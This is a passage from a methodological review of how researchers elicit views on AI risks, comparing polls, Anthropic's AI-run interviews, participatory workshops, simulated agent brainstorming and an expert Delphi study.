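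The sequel, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), asked who should prevent such harms. Participants read stories written by GPT-4 instead of writing their own, because stories by people tended to mix several harms together. Forty Americans each read three stories and proposed four remedies per story, naming who should act and what they should do. The team merged similar proposals and dropped those that no policy could bring about, which left 228. Participants assigned 27% of these to the government, 26% to technology companies and 21% to news publishers.

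Another 86 people then rated the proposals, and the government did much worse. For each of ten harms, the researchers looked at the five proposals rated highest in priority. News publishers were responsible for 36% of these, technology companies for 22%, schools for 18% and the government for only 10%.

The two results measure different things. The team had merged duplicates, so the 27% is a share of distinct proposals, and an idea counted once even if ten people had proposed it. Participants proposed many different actions for governments, including bans on AI in particular industries, which they assigned to nobody else. But proposals to ban or limit AI got some of the lowest ratings, regardless of who was supposed to act. Raters gave an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7 to the idea that companies should obtain users' consent before training personalised systems on their data. Only one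 person had proposed this, so it would have been at the bottom of a count of how often people thought of each remedy.

### Hopes and harms on a list

The Anthropic Public Record is a poll that YouGov conducted for Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Unlike a survey of a chatbot's customers, the poll includes people who don't use AI.

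Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choices were curing diseases (48%) and helping people with disabilities (36%). From a list of 20 possible harms, they then flagged those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64%. Cognitive dependency, in which people become unable to think for themselves, worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%.

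Anthropic warns that its figures for hopes and fears aren't comparable, so they don't show that more Americans fear for jobs than hope for cures. Respondents chose three hopes from a list of 17, which means the average hope got only 17.6%, and the 48% for cures is very high. They could flag as many harms as they liked, and Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point on the scale as worried, from the slightly uneasy to the terrified.

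A fixed list is most useful for comparing groups, because everybody answers the same question. Job loss was the top fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state. A list also reminds people of harms they wouldn't have thought of. For each of the 20 harms listed, at least a quarter of respondents expressed some worry. The average person was worried about at least six of them, based on the sum of the published figures.

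### Interviews run by an AI

In December 2025, after a trial of 1,250 interviews with professionals, Anthropic invited Claude's users to talk to an AI interviewer for 10 to 15 minutes. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer was a version of Claude that asked everyone the same list of questions and improvised follow-up questions. Another copy of the model then sorted the answers into categories.

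Two participants published their transcripts, one in a blog post called *anthropic research subject #80,508* and the other in a file called *what the ai*. Both transcripts have the same core questions in the same order. The interviewer first asked what the person had last used a chatbot for, then what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything in their life. Next it asked about an experience that came close to this vision. The question of whether AI might develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values came only after these, and the interviewer finished by asking if there was anything to add.

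The follow-up questions could change how an answer was categorised. In *what the ai*, the participant wished for help with 3D modelling, and the interviewer asked about "the larger hope or vision behind that". Anthropic found that many people who first mentioned productivity then said they really wanted time with their families. Its model put 18.8% of people in a category for doing better work and 11.1% in one for free time. A list of hopes would have recorded the first answer but not the reason behind it. But the wording of the follow-up implies that a larger hope exists, which makes it awkward for people to say they just want to get through email faster.

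Hopes for society were much rarer in the interviews than in the poll. Only 9.4% of interviewees mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease, poverty or climate change, whereas 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Most of this difference probably comes from the questions, because the interviewer asked what AI could do in the person's own life, and each interviewee's wishes went into a single category. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Claude users care less about curing diseases than other people do.

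### Job loss at 64% and at 25%

The poll and the interviews had different respondents and different questions, which may explain why one found far more worry about jobs. A change in public opinion can't explain it, because the two took place within weeks of each other.

| Respondents | Worried, when given a list | Raised it in an open interview |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 64% | Unknown |
| Americans who don't use AI | 70% | Unknown |
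| Americans who use AI at work every day | 54% | Unknown |
| North American Claude users who volunteered | Unknown | 24.6% |

The gap between 64% and 24.6% is about 39 points. Replacing the general public with people who use AI at work every day, while keeping the list, reduces the gap by ten points. The remaining 29 points are the difference between two groups of AI users who answered different questions.

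Some of those 29 points may still come from the sample. The interviewees had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and the poll's heaviest AI users were less worried than the public about every harm on the list. But if the format made no difference, only about a quarter of the Claude users would have said they were worried about job loss when shown the list. Among the groups Anthropic describes, daily users had the lowest share worried about job loss, at 54%.

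Claude users might even be more worried than other people who use AI at work. In the poll, Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more likely to worry about job loss than those with no education beyond high school. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the interviews, found that people whose work AI had sped up more were generally more afraid for their own jobs. The drop from 70% among non-users to 54% among daily users therefore doesn't show that worry keeps falling with heavier use.

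The difference in categories doesn't explain the gap either. The interview figure includes worries about wages and inequality as well as job loss, so a count of job loss alone would be lower and further from the poll figure.

The question's format therefore probably accounts for most of the difference. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average, while the poll's respondents were worried about at least six of the harms they were shown, or about 2.6 times as many. The ratio of 64% to 24.6% is also 2.6. So showing people a list seems to make them report more worries in general, not just about jobs, though six is a minimum and the two studies divided up the harms differently.

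Pollsters have seen this effect when they changed only the question. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most in their vote. Among those who heard a list of issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered without a list.

"Format" here covers several differences. The poll's list reminded people of job loss, and even slight worry counted. The interviewer asked how AI might go against people's own vision, not what they were worried about. Someone whose vision is help with 3D models may talk about art and never mention a fear for their job that they would have admitted to a pollster. If 54% of the Claude users had that fear, the same share as among daily users in the poll, then slightly fewer than half of those who had it mentioned it.

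An experiment could settle much of this. A researcher would invite random groups of Claude users and of the public, then randomly give half of each group the list and the other half the interview. That would fill in the empty cells of the table. A third version, with a single open question about worries and no interviewer, would show whether the conversation itself affects the answers.

Until then, 64% is the better estimate of how many Americans are at least somewhat worried about AI and jobs. The interview figure is closer to how many Claude users think of this concern unprompted. It may matter most to those users, since concern about jobs and the economy predicted interviewees' overall attitude to AI better than any other concern did.

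### Worries from experience and worries about the future

An open interview can record whether a person has experienced a harm or only expects it. Anthropic had its model look for this distinction anywhere in the conversation. The table gives percentages of all interviewees.

| Benefit or harm | Mentioned it | Had met it | Expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning gains | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| Cognitive atrophy (loss of thinking skills) | 17% | 8% | 9% |
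| Time saved | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Time lost, or gains that proved an illusion | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Loss of work or income | 18% | 4% | 14% |

Most complaints about unreliable answers came from experience, but fewer than a quarter of the people who talked about losing work or income had seen it happen. One of the 4% who had, a technical support worker, reported being laid off in favour of an AI system. The sample may contain too few such people, because losing an income is a reason to cancel a paid subscription. It also misses people who gave up on chatbots because of wrong answers.

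People count as having "met" a harm even if they only saw it in someone else. Teachers reported cognitive atrophy more often (24%) than students (16%) or people in skilled trades (4%), and were presumably talking about their pupils. A teacher may notice a decline that a student doesn't, but may also blame AI for a decline with another cause.

Some harms are also easier to notice than others. Anyone can catch a false citation by looking it up, but people whose reasoning has become slightly worse may have no way of telling. The figures for learning, by contrast, may overstate the benefit, because people can feel that they have learned something when they haven't. One South Korean interviewee got excellent grades by memorising answers from AI, but admitted to not really learning the material. Nobody tested the 30% who reported learning gains. The table therefore shows what people believe they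 have experienced, and it probably understates slow harms.

The poll also used a different question to examine the fear of losing one's ability to think. Anthropic asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Anthropic concludes that dependency is so far mostly something people fear will happen.

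The result shows that most people who fear dependency don't think they depend on AI themselves. But part of the pattern would appear even if dependency played no role, because non-users worry more and have no AI use to disrupt. Suppose half the population uses AI. Half of the users and 62% of the non-users worry about dependency, so 56% of everyone does, as in the poll. Suppose also that 52% of users, worried or not, would feel significant disruption, and that no non-users would. Then about 23% of the worried and 30% of the unworried would feel disrupted, although worry makes no difference among users. These invented figures reproduce about half the gap that Anthropic found. To learn more, researchers would have to compare worried and unworried people who use AI equally often.

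People can also face disruption without having lost an ability, as when a driver's car breaks down but the driver can still walk. And a parent may worry about dependency because of a child's homework, regardless of the parent's own use of AI. The interviews don't contradict the poll, because the interviews were about skills that people had seen decline and the poll was about inconvenience.

### Question order and the interviewer's manner

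The interviewer asked Claude users about their concerns after they had described their hopes and a good experience with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have led people to dwell on the positive side and on conflicts between hopes and fears, and that they may have put less effort into the later questions. According to Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study, 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their vision, but 88.1% gave one about their concerns. Those who gave no substantive answer about concerns may have had none, or may have been tired of answering questions.

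Anthropic's main finding from the interviews was that people who mentioned a benefit were more likely than others to mention the matching harm, such as cognitive atrophy for learning gains. The company argues that the order of the questions can't fully explain this, because the link would then be about equally strong for every pair. Instead, the benefit and harm occurred together between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as they would by chance, depending on the pair. This is a fair argument against order explaining everything, but order could still have strengthened every link, some more than others. The argument also doesn't address whether fewer people raised concerns because the question came late.

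Both published transcripts suggest that some participants held back until the end. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the participant answered the question about concerns with remarks on tools that rewrite users' instructions. The participant mentioned only later, when the interviewer asked for anything else, that a chatbot had fed their distress and left them in a bad mental state for several days. The participant in *what the ai* also waited until the closing question to say that overly agreeable chatbots can contribute to psychosis. Two transcripts can't show how common this was, but the published shares for each concern come from answers to the earlier question, so they would leave out worries raised only at the end.

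The opening message may also have discouraged such accounts, because it asked people not to share anything private, including health details. This request protects participants, but those who follow it may leave out some of the most serious harms and benefits they have experienced.

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object to the use of an AI interviewer. They argue that a good human interviewer responds to tone and manner, draws on shared experience, and tells readers how their own background may have affected the conversation. A program working from fixed instructions can't do these things. Anthropic also didn't publish the instructions behind the study's follow-up questions.

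The missing instructions are the more serious problem for anyone using the percentages, because follow-ups affect what people talk about. In the transcripts, the interviewer also praised people freely, calling one reply "beautifully articulated". Human interviewers usually learn to avoid this, since approval encourages people to say more of the same. But the program treated 80,508 people more uniformly than hundreds of human interviewers would have, and when the blogger described the distressing conversation, it asked a sensible question about how to prevent such harm.

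It isn't clear how much the conversation added. Anthropic's team was surprised by how open people were, but a commenter on the Hybrid Horizons essay who has run large surveys inside products reported getting intensely personal answers from simple open questions.

### Who sorted the answers and who paid

Anthropic published two figures for the share of people who raised unreliability in the same interviews. The figure was 26.7% when its model classified the answers to the question about concerns, and 37% when the model searched the whole conversation. Many people evidently complained about wrong answers while talking about something else. The ten-point difference is as large as the one between all Americans and daily AI users on job loss, although it comes from the same people answering the same questions. For cognitive atrophy, the two methods gave almost the same result, 16.3% and 17%.

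The second analysis relied even more on the model's judgement. Nobody had asked interviewees for their occupation or career stage, so Claude inferred both from passing remarks. It could infer career stage in only about half of the cases. Anthropic compared people's fears with its own measure of exposure, the share of a job's tasks for which people use Claude. For every ten percentage points of exposure, the share of people who saw a threat to their own job rose by 1.3 percentage points.

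That relationship is plausible, but the same model inferred both the occupation and the fear from the same transcript. If Claude is more likely to classify a vague remark about the future as fear when a software engineer makes it than when a teacher does, some of the correlation comes from Claude's classifications. Anthropic acknowledges that the inferences could be wrong and that its measures count only what people happened to mention. It recommends confirming the results by asking people about these topics directly in structured surveys.

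The study's size doesn't correct for who took part. With about 23,000 North American interviewees, the random error on the 24.6% is about 0.6 points, as small as the poll's. But all of them were volunteers with personal accounts, since Anthropic doesn't offer the interviewer on its commercial products. Someone who uses Claude only because their employer requires it, and resents it, couldn't take part through a work account. Anthropic lists self-selection as a limitation in both of its analyses.

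Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* calls the second analysis marketing, because the company's own staff report that its users feel empowered. The post is a polemic, but Anthropic did write the questions, supply the interviewer, sort the answers with its own product and choose which quotations to publish. An outside firm did the poll's fieldwork, which removes some of these concerns. Anthropic still presented the poll's results, including the finding that 71% of Americans want the government involved in regulating AI, alongside its own policy proposals, which include compulsory independent testing of the most advanced models.

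Some of the results are unfavorable to the sponsor. Only 15% of Americans said they trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the poll. Publishing such a result is some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show whether the wording or the coding was slanted. Outside researchers could check the coding by sorting a random sample of the interviews themselves, without seeing Claude's labels or the parts that reveal the interviewee's job.

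## Workshops: identifying risks in groups

Workshop participants can add to or dispute one another's ideas, whereas people who answer a survey don't see what others wrote. The discussion can turn a vague worry into a specific risk and expose a weak claim before a researcher counts it.

*How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (Woodruff, Shelby et al., 2024) records a discussion of AI and job losses among lawyers in Columbus, Ohio. One had read that AI would take over three hundred million jobs. Another remarked that this would put the whole of the US out of work. A third said that such forecasts are usually wrong, but that losing even fifty million jobs would have serious effects. In a survey, nobody would have challenged the first lawyer's figure. But a group can correct a mistake only if one of its members knows better, and nobody in the published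 exchange pointed out that the figure came from a Goldman Sachs report and referred to jobs at risk of automation worldwide.

### What it costs to think in a group

People in a group lose time waiting to speak, which psychologists call production blocking. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, groups of four to seven people had an hour and 45 minutes. If six people share that time equally and speak one at a time, each gets at most 17.5 minutes, while a typical participant in Particip-AI spent 25 minutes on the survey. People who have to wait may forget an idea or decide that the conversation has moved on. One member of each group typed the notes for everybody, so ideas also had to wait to be written down, and one participant suggested using automatic transcription instead.

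People also hold back because they fear judgement, and how much they hold back depends on who else is in the room. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) describes separate workshops for lay people and professionals in Argentina and Peru. The researchers thought that lay people might not want to discuss their health in front of doctors, and that doctors might not speak frankly about patients in front of the public. Separate groups probably make both sides more candid, but they also prevent patients from hearing and disputing doctors' views.

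Early suggestions can keep a group from considering other ideas, and some members leave the thinking to others. Having people write before they talk is a simple remedy for both problems. Woodruff and colleagues gave each participant about ten minutes to describe expected changes in their industry on large cards before opening the discussion. The 54 participants filled in 140 cards, which also recorded what people thought before hearing from the others.

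Workshops reach few people because the groups have to be small. According to Govers and colleagues, fewer than four people can limit the range of ideas, and with more than seven, dominant speakers delay everyone else. The 295 respondents to Particip-AI would have filled 59 groups of five, each with its own table and usually its own facilitator.

### A Futures Wheel for a chatbot companion

Govers and colleagues invented a chatbot called Salieri that offers company and emotional support, and asked teams to assess it as if they were its developers. Some of the teams used a Futures Wheel, which works as follows:

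1. The team writes a trend in the centre, in this case that chatbot companions become mainstream.
2. It asks what would happen next, and puts the answers in a first ring if every member finds them plausible.
3. It asks the same question about each answer in the first ring, which produces a second ring, and then repeats the step for a third.
4. Only then does it mark each consequence as positive, negative or neutral. It adds related risks and benefits and groups them.
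5. For each risk, it proposes something that the company, public officials or users could do.

The table follows two invented branches of such a wheel.

| Ring | Harmful branch | Helpful branch |
|---|---|---|
| First | Lonely people talk to a companion every evening | Shy people rehearse difficult conversations with a companion |
| Second | They stop calling their friends, who then stop calling them | Some of them make up with a relative |
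| Third | The company withdraws the companion, and they have nobody to turn to | The relative starts to visit |
| Possible action | The company gives long notice and has the companion encourage contact with friends | None needed |

The harmful branch ends with the withdrawal of a chatbot, a harm that does not clearly fit anywhere in Particip-AI. A Futures Wheel can reach it because the first ring describes a product that works and people like. The company could act at two points in the chain, by protecting friendships early or by softening the withdrawal later.

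Each step is a guess, however, and the uncertainty accumulates. If each of the three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the last has a 12.5% chance of happening (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

The rule that everyone must agree keeps out far-fetched ideas, but it can also keep out sound warnings. Suppose each of five members has an 80% chance of accepting a sound warning, and they decide independently. All five would accept it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Discussion may improve those odds if the person who raised the warning can persuade the others. A team could also keep rejected ideas in a corner of the sheet to review later.

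### An Empathy Map for the same chatbot

An Empathy Map describes the product from one person's point of view. The team writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels in connection with it. Govers and colleagues had each team make two maps, one for a person its members found easy to relate to and one for a person they found hard to relate to. Teams could use ready-made characters or invent their own.

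The invented map below is about a 74-year-old widower, a retired bus driver who has used Salieri for six months.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sees | An advertisement for a friend who is always there |
| Says | "It's just a bit of company" |
| Does | Talks to Salieri until two in the morning |
| Hears | His daughter calling it a machine |
| Thinks | It understands him better than she does |
| Feels | Calm during the conversation, ashamed afterwards |

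The team then marks the entries as positive, negative or neutral and works out risks from them, as with the wheel. It might notice that shame leads the man to hide how much he uses the chatbot, so his daughter doesn't realise he has stopped sleeping. Survey designers can also use the difference between what he says and what he thinks, because he would probably tell a pollster that the chatbot was just a bit of company.

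But the man and his feelings are made up. The workshop participants were 22 to 55 years old, with an average age of 31, and all had a university degree. A real widower might say that he isn't ashamed and that the subscription price bothers him. An Empathy Map therefore records what one group believes about another. Showing the finished map to a few people like the one it describes would be an easy way to correct it.

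### Teams with and without an AI assistant

Govers and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could make up for some weaknesses of group work. They first designed a tool in five workshops with 28 people. In two workshops, participants worked without AI and described the help they would have liked. The researchers then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that posted an idea every five to seven minutes. In the other three workshops, people found these interruptions intrusive, and one participant called them "patronising". The final version gave short hints, grouped similar notes, and looked up related cases in the AI Incident Database, but only when asked.

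The researchers tested this version in ten workshops with 54 new participants. Six teams assessed Salieri, and four assessed an invented medical system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. The Salieri teams used a Futures Wheel, an Empathy Map or a blank page, with one team with the assistant and one without for each method. The kidney teams, two of which had the assistant, used only the wheel and the map.

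Five raters then scored every benefit, risk and mitigation. They worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.71 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The table gives the average scores for the risks.

| Measure | Scale | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without |
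|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 1–5 | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Probability | 1–7 | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity | 1–5 | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Ease of engaging with the idea | 1–5 | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Uniqueness to this product | 1–3 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty | 1–3 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Number of risks | | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |

For the chatbot, the assisted teams' risks scored higher on the first four measures. The gains were modest, at 5% to 8% of the full scale. Mitigations improved more, with average plausibility rising from 3.31 to 3.94. The assistant made no clear difference to how original the chatbot risks were.

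For the kidney system, the clear gains were in the uniqueness of the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations, which rose from 3.68 to 3.85. The assisted kidney teams listed benefits that were less specific to the product than the unassisted teams did.

The assisted chatbot teams produced 242 ideas, 48% more than the 163 from the others. But 39 of the 79 extra ideas were benefits, 24 were mitigations, and only 16 were risks. Someone who wants a longer list of risks should therefore expect an increase of about 20%. For the kidney system, the paper's text gives an increase of 22%, but its counts of 138 and 98 give 41%.

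Govers and colleagues suggest that the assistant helped less with the kidney system because teams need some expertise to build on its suggestions. That is plausible, since the assisted kidney teams had no members from health or the life sciences. The difference could also be due to chance. The assistant's effect on the plausibility of kidney risks was 0.05, with a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the 0.30 measured for the chatbot.

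The small number of teams also limits the chatbot result. The significance tests used hundreds of ratings, but the ideas came from only three teams with the chatbot and three without. One unusually knowledgeable team could raise the scores of dozens of ideas. Even if the chatbot made no difference, the team using it would do better for all three methods in one of every eight experiments by chance. Only a repeat with many more teams could separate the chatbot's effect from differences between the teams.

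The assistant also changed how participants felt. Those who assessed the chatbot with its help were less anxious (1.77 out of 5, compared with 2.47) and more confident that they could assess risks (3.80, compared with 3.03). They were also more comfortable about using such a chatbot or recommending it to a friend or relative. This isn't necessarily good, because the task was to look for dangers. Participants may have relaxed because they had found ways to reduce the risks, or because they trusted the assistant too much. One participant said that under time pressure the group became "less critical of what the tool said".

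Most teams turned to the assistant when they were stuck or short of time, and less than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. The risks it suggested were mainly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people more often thought of slow effects on society. This suggests using the assistant after a team has run out of its own ideas.

For the chatbot, the average plausibility of risks in the Futures Wheel fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third, perhaps because raters found it hard to see how a consequence three steps away could come from a chatbot. Severity hardly changed. Third-ring risks were no more novel than first-ring ones, which gives little support to the hope that the outer rings hold the most surprising risks. Risks from Empathy Maps were rated more plausible, severe and novel than those from any ring for the chatbot, but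 less severe than those from the wheel for the kidney system. With so few teams, these comparisons can't show which method is better.

### Brainstorming without people

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, replaced workshop participants with language models. Their program begins with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. It asks a language model to take on each role and name who else the product affects, then does the same for every new role. Each role then becomes an agent, a copy of the model instructed to think like a parent or a pharmacist, for example. The agents suggest risks and pass them on to the agents they are connected to.

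The connections form a small-world network, in which most links join similar roles and a few join distant ones. The program ranks each risk by the total betweenness centrality of the roles that raised it. Betweenness centrality measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. If a parent connects many pairs of otherwise distant roles and a product manager connects few, a risk that only the parent raised ranks above one that only the product manager raised. The idea is that people who connect two communities notice problems that neither community sees.

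Zhou and colleagues used a benchmark of 244 distinct risks of chatbot companions from eight workshops with 45 AI practitioners. On a five-point scale for novelty, the risks their method ranked highest scored 3.48, compared with 2.32 for risks from a single request to a language model and 2.98 for those from a group of agents without the network.

These scores don't show that the simulation finds risks that people miss, because the researchers scored only risks that both the practitioners and the simulations had raised. The simulated parent, for example, earned the top novelty rating for warning that people could rely too much on the chatbot, but practitioners had raised this risk too. Of the practitioners' 244 risks, 108 (44%) matched one from the simulations. The other 136 matter more for anyone tempted to skip the workshops, since the simulations missed more than half of what people found.

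The benchmark may not be purely human either. Zhou and colleagues took it from the workshops of Govers and colleagues, who list only five chatbot workshops without an AI assistant, with 26 participants in total. Unless the benchmark's other three practitioners came from unpublished sessions, some of the practitioners had an AI assistant.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, make Futures Wheels in 11 teams. Five teams first read a list of risks from the practitioners, and six read a list of the same length from the simulation.

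| Average per team | Practitioners' list | Simulated list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All rings | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Eleven teams are enough to show that the procedure works in practice and that the idea deserves a larger trial, but too few to establish that the simulated list was better. The paper reports neither a significance test nor how much the teams varied. A gap of 5.5 risks between groups of five and six teams would be statistically significant only if teams typically differed from their group's average by about four risks or less. Counts of around 18 vary by that much through chance alone, and differences in how talkative teams are add to the variation.

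The lists differed in style as well as origin. The simulated list used plain sentences, such as a warning that the chatbot might miss signs of a crisis, while the practitioners' list had abstract entries like "Difficulties in legislating effectively". A clearer list may have been easier to build on, regardless of its origin. Teams with the simulated list also named an average of 3.5 failures of the AI system itself, while the other teams named none. This may be because half of the 20 risks on the simulated list were technical.

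Nobody rated the quality of the teams' risks, so the longer wheels may contain more repetition or weaker ideas. Every team also started with a list, and both lists could have helped people or kept them from thinking of other risks. A better trial would add teams with no list, write all the lists in the same style, and have raters judge the results without knowing which team produced them.

Simulating participants doesn't count as participation, because a language model playing a parent neither uses the chatbot nor is affected by it. A real parent can report something that happened to their child last week, tell the researchers that they are asking the wrong question, or refuse to take part. Zhou and colleagues agree that their tool can't replace people. They warn that it may produce caricatures of marginalised groups, and that nobody should submit its output to a regulator as evidence from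 the people affected.

The simulation may still be useful for deciding whom to invite. If simulating a pharmacist produces a warning about misunderstood medication advice, the organiser has a reason to invite a real pharmacist.

### Asking lay people in six countries

The largest of these workshop projects is the Global AI Dialogues, which began at the Technical University of Munich. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) reports that 284 people took part, in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. Participants met between July and December 2024 to discuss either generative AI or facial processing, which includes face recognition.

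*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops on generative AI with 76 people in Nigeria, Japan and Germany. Most lasted six hours, and those in Japan lasted three and a half. Participants received reading material in advance, heard short talks, and used AI tools to make a greeting card from their city. Each group then chose education, public services or the arts, and mapped the consequences of widespread AI use in that field in up to four rings. When ideas ran out, the facilitator handed out cards with critical questions from research on AI risks. Holding the cards back until then keeps participants' own ideas largely separate from prompted ones, if someone notes when the cards were handed out.

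The groups next voted on which consequences to discuss and rated their likelihood and severity. They agreed on a desirable goal, listed who might gain or lose from it, and worked backwards to the measures needed to reach it. To prevent a few people from dominating, the groups agreed on discussion rules, and the facilitators, who had all received two hours of training, monitored speaking time.

The results contain local detail that a general list of risks would leave out. All five Nigerian groups chose education. They said that booksellers and people who couldn't afford mobile data might lose out, and they listed bad government and a lack of resources among the obstacles. Two people who tick "inequality" on a survey can mean different things, such as the price of data or biased marking, and a workshop gives them time to explain.

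Every group in the three countries gave generative AI a place in its desirable future, although the instructions allowed them to leave it out. Ullstein and colleagues also found that more than 90% of participants in the discussions of each technology wanted legally binding rules. Neither result is an estimate of public opinion. The participants had volunteered for a day about AI, and most already viewed it positively. Each group also started from the assumption that AI had become established, for example as a personal learning companion for every pupil. Few people are likely to reject such a future after working for hours on how to make it go well. Hohendanner and colleagues do not claim that their findings are representative.

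### Knowledge workers in 2023 and citizens since

The lawyers who argued about job losses took part in one of seven workshops that Google researchers held in July 2023. Each brought together seven or eight people from one industry for three hours. Besides law, the industries were advertising, business communications, education, journalism, mental health and software development.

Most participants expected generative AI to do tedious work, such as taking notes, while people checked the results. They thought some entry-level jobs would disappear but didn't expect their industries to change fundamentally. There were exceptions, including a journalist who feared having to change careers. Participants worried more about AI adding to trends they already disliked, such as deskilling, in which work comes to require less expertise.

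These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because the cards asked about the next one to two years and participants were judging the chatbots of mid-2023. Participants also knew that Google was running the study and that more researchers were watching from another room or online, which may have made some participants cautious. The workshops are still a good record of how professionals reasoned at the time. Participants often compared AI with tools they knew, such as legal databases, and assumed that existing reviews by senior colleagues would catch its mistakes.

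Researchers at the University of Southampton let members of the public design AI systems. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops held in 2024 and 2025. The first two had eight and six participants, including priests, journalists and retirees. They completed stories about AI agents, built 14 models of the agents from materials such as Lego and modelling clay, and described how each might help or harm a community. In the third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, research and charities judged whether the ideas were feasible and placed them on a timeline from 2025 to 2035.

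One lesson they drew was that participation should continue over time. Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more points of view, but the people who had built the models never heard the experts discuss them. So the model builders couldn't object if an expert misunderstood an idea or dropped the part they cared about most.

Another lesson was that lay people and experts didn't mean the same thing by "agent" or even "artificial intelligence", so the team began with an introduction to AI. Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that an introduction by computer scientists can steer participants. This is hard to avoid, because people who know little about a technology can't say much about its risks, and whoever explains it chooses the examples.

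The last lesson was that someone has to turn a clay model into instructions an engineer can follow. The third workshop was a first attempt at this, but it produced opinions about feasibility rather than working systems. Participants also had no way to make anyone act on their ideas, whereas in some consultations the sponsor promises in advance to respond.

### From a plausible risk to a known harm

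Workshops are good at showing how a harm might come about, whom it might affect, and what people disagree about. But the disagreements are lost unless somebody records them. A finished Futures Wheel contains the consequences that everyone accepted, so a reader can't tell which ones people argued about. The facilitators' notes in the Global AI Dialogues and the transcripts from Google's workshops record more of the disagreement than the sheets on the wall do.

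Counting workshop notes doesn't show how common a concern is. If three of five groups mention job loss, that doesn't mean 60% of participants are worried about it, because one person in each group may have raised it while the others merely found it plausible. The absence of a concern from a small workshop also means little, because each person has only a small chance of mentioning a rare one.

After a workshop, a survey can measure how widely other people share the participants' priorities. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), which describes a workshop with mainly US-based participants, recommends large surveys for this purpose. Holding the workshop first also gives pollsters items to ask about that they might not have thought of.

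Votes and ratings cannot show that a plausible risk will occur. A probability rating of 4.83 out of 7 is a judgement, and nobody has yet compared these judgements with actual events. The assistant's search of the AI Incident Database was a small step towards doing so. It found real cases of romance fraud involving relationship chatbots, which shows that this harm has happened but not how often. To test the invented chain about lonely people, researchers would have to follow people who use an AI companion and similar people who don't, and see whether the users call their friends less.

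## How the public's list compares with those of experts, developers and incident records

The public, experts and developers give differing lists of AI risks, so it matters which group a researcher asks. Checking which list best matches the harms on record is an imperfect way to judge them, because public databases of AI incidents consist mostly of events that reached the news.

Comparing lists requires sorting their risks into the same categories. Many studies use the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues compiled from existing lists of AI risks. It now holds 1,725 risks from 74 lists, sorted into 24 types that range from unfair discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Rowe and colleagues compared the repository with the harms they found on Reddit. A risk enters the repository when a researcher writes about it, whether or not it has ever happened.

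### What experts rank highest

A Delphi study asks a panel of experts the same questions several times. The experts answer separately and anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. As in a workshop, they can learn from one another's arguments, but they don't have to wait to speak and don't know which arguments came from prominent experts.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings, the written comments and an AI-generated summary of them. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

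For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. An expert who gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would be predicting an average severity of 3.15 and a 15% chance of catastrophe. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes further precautions specific to AI.

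| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
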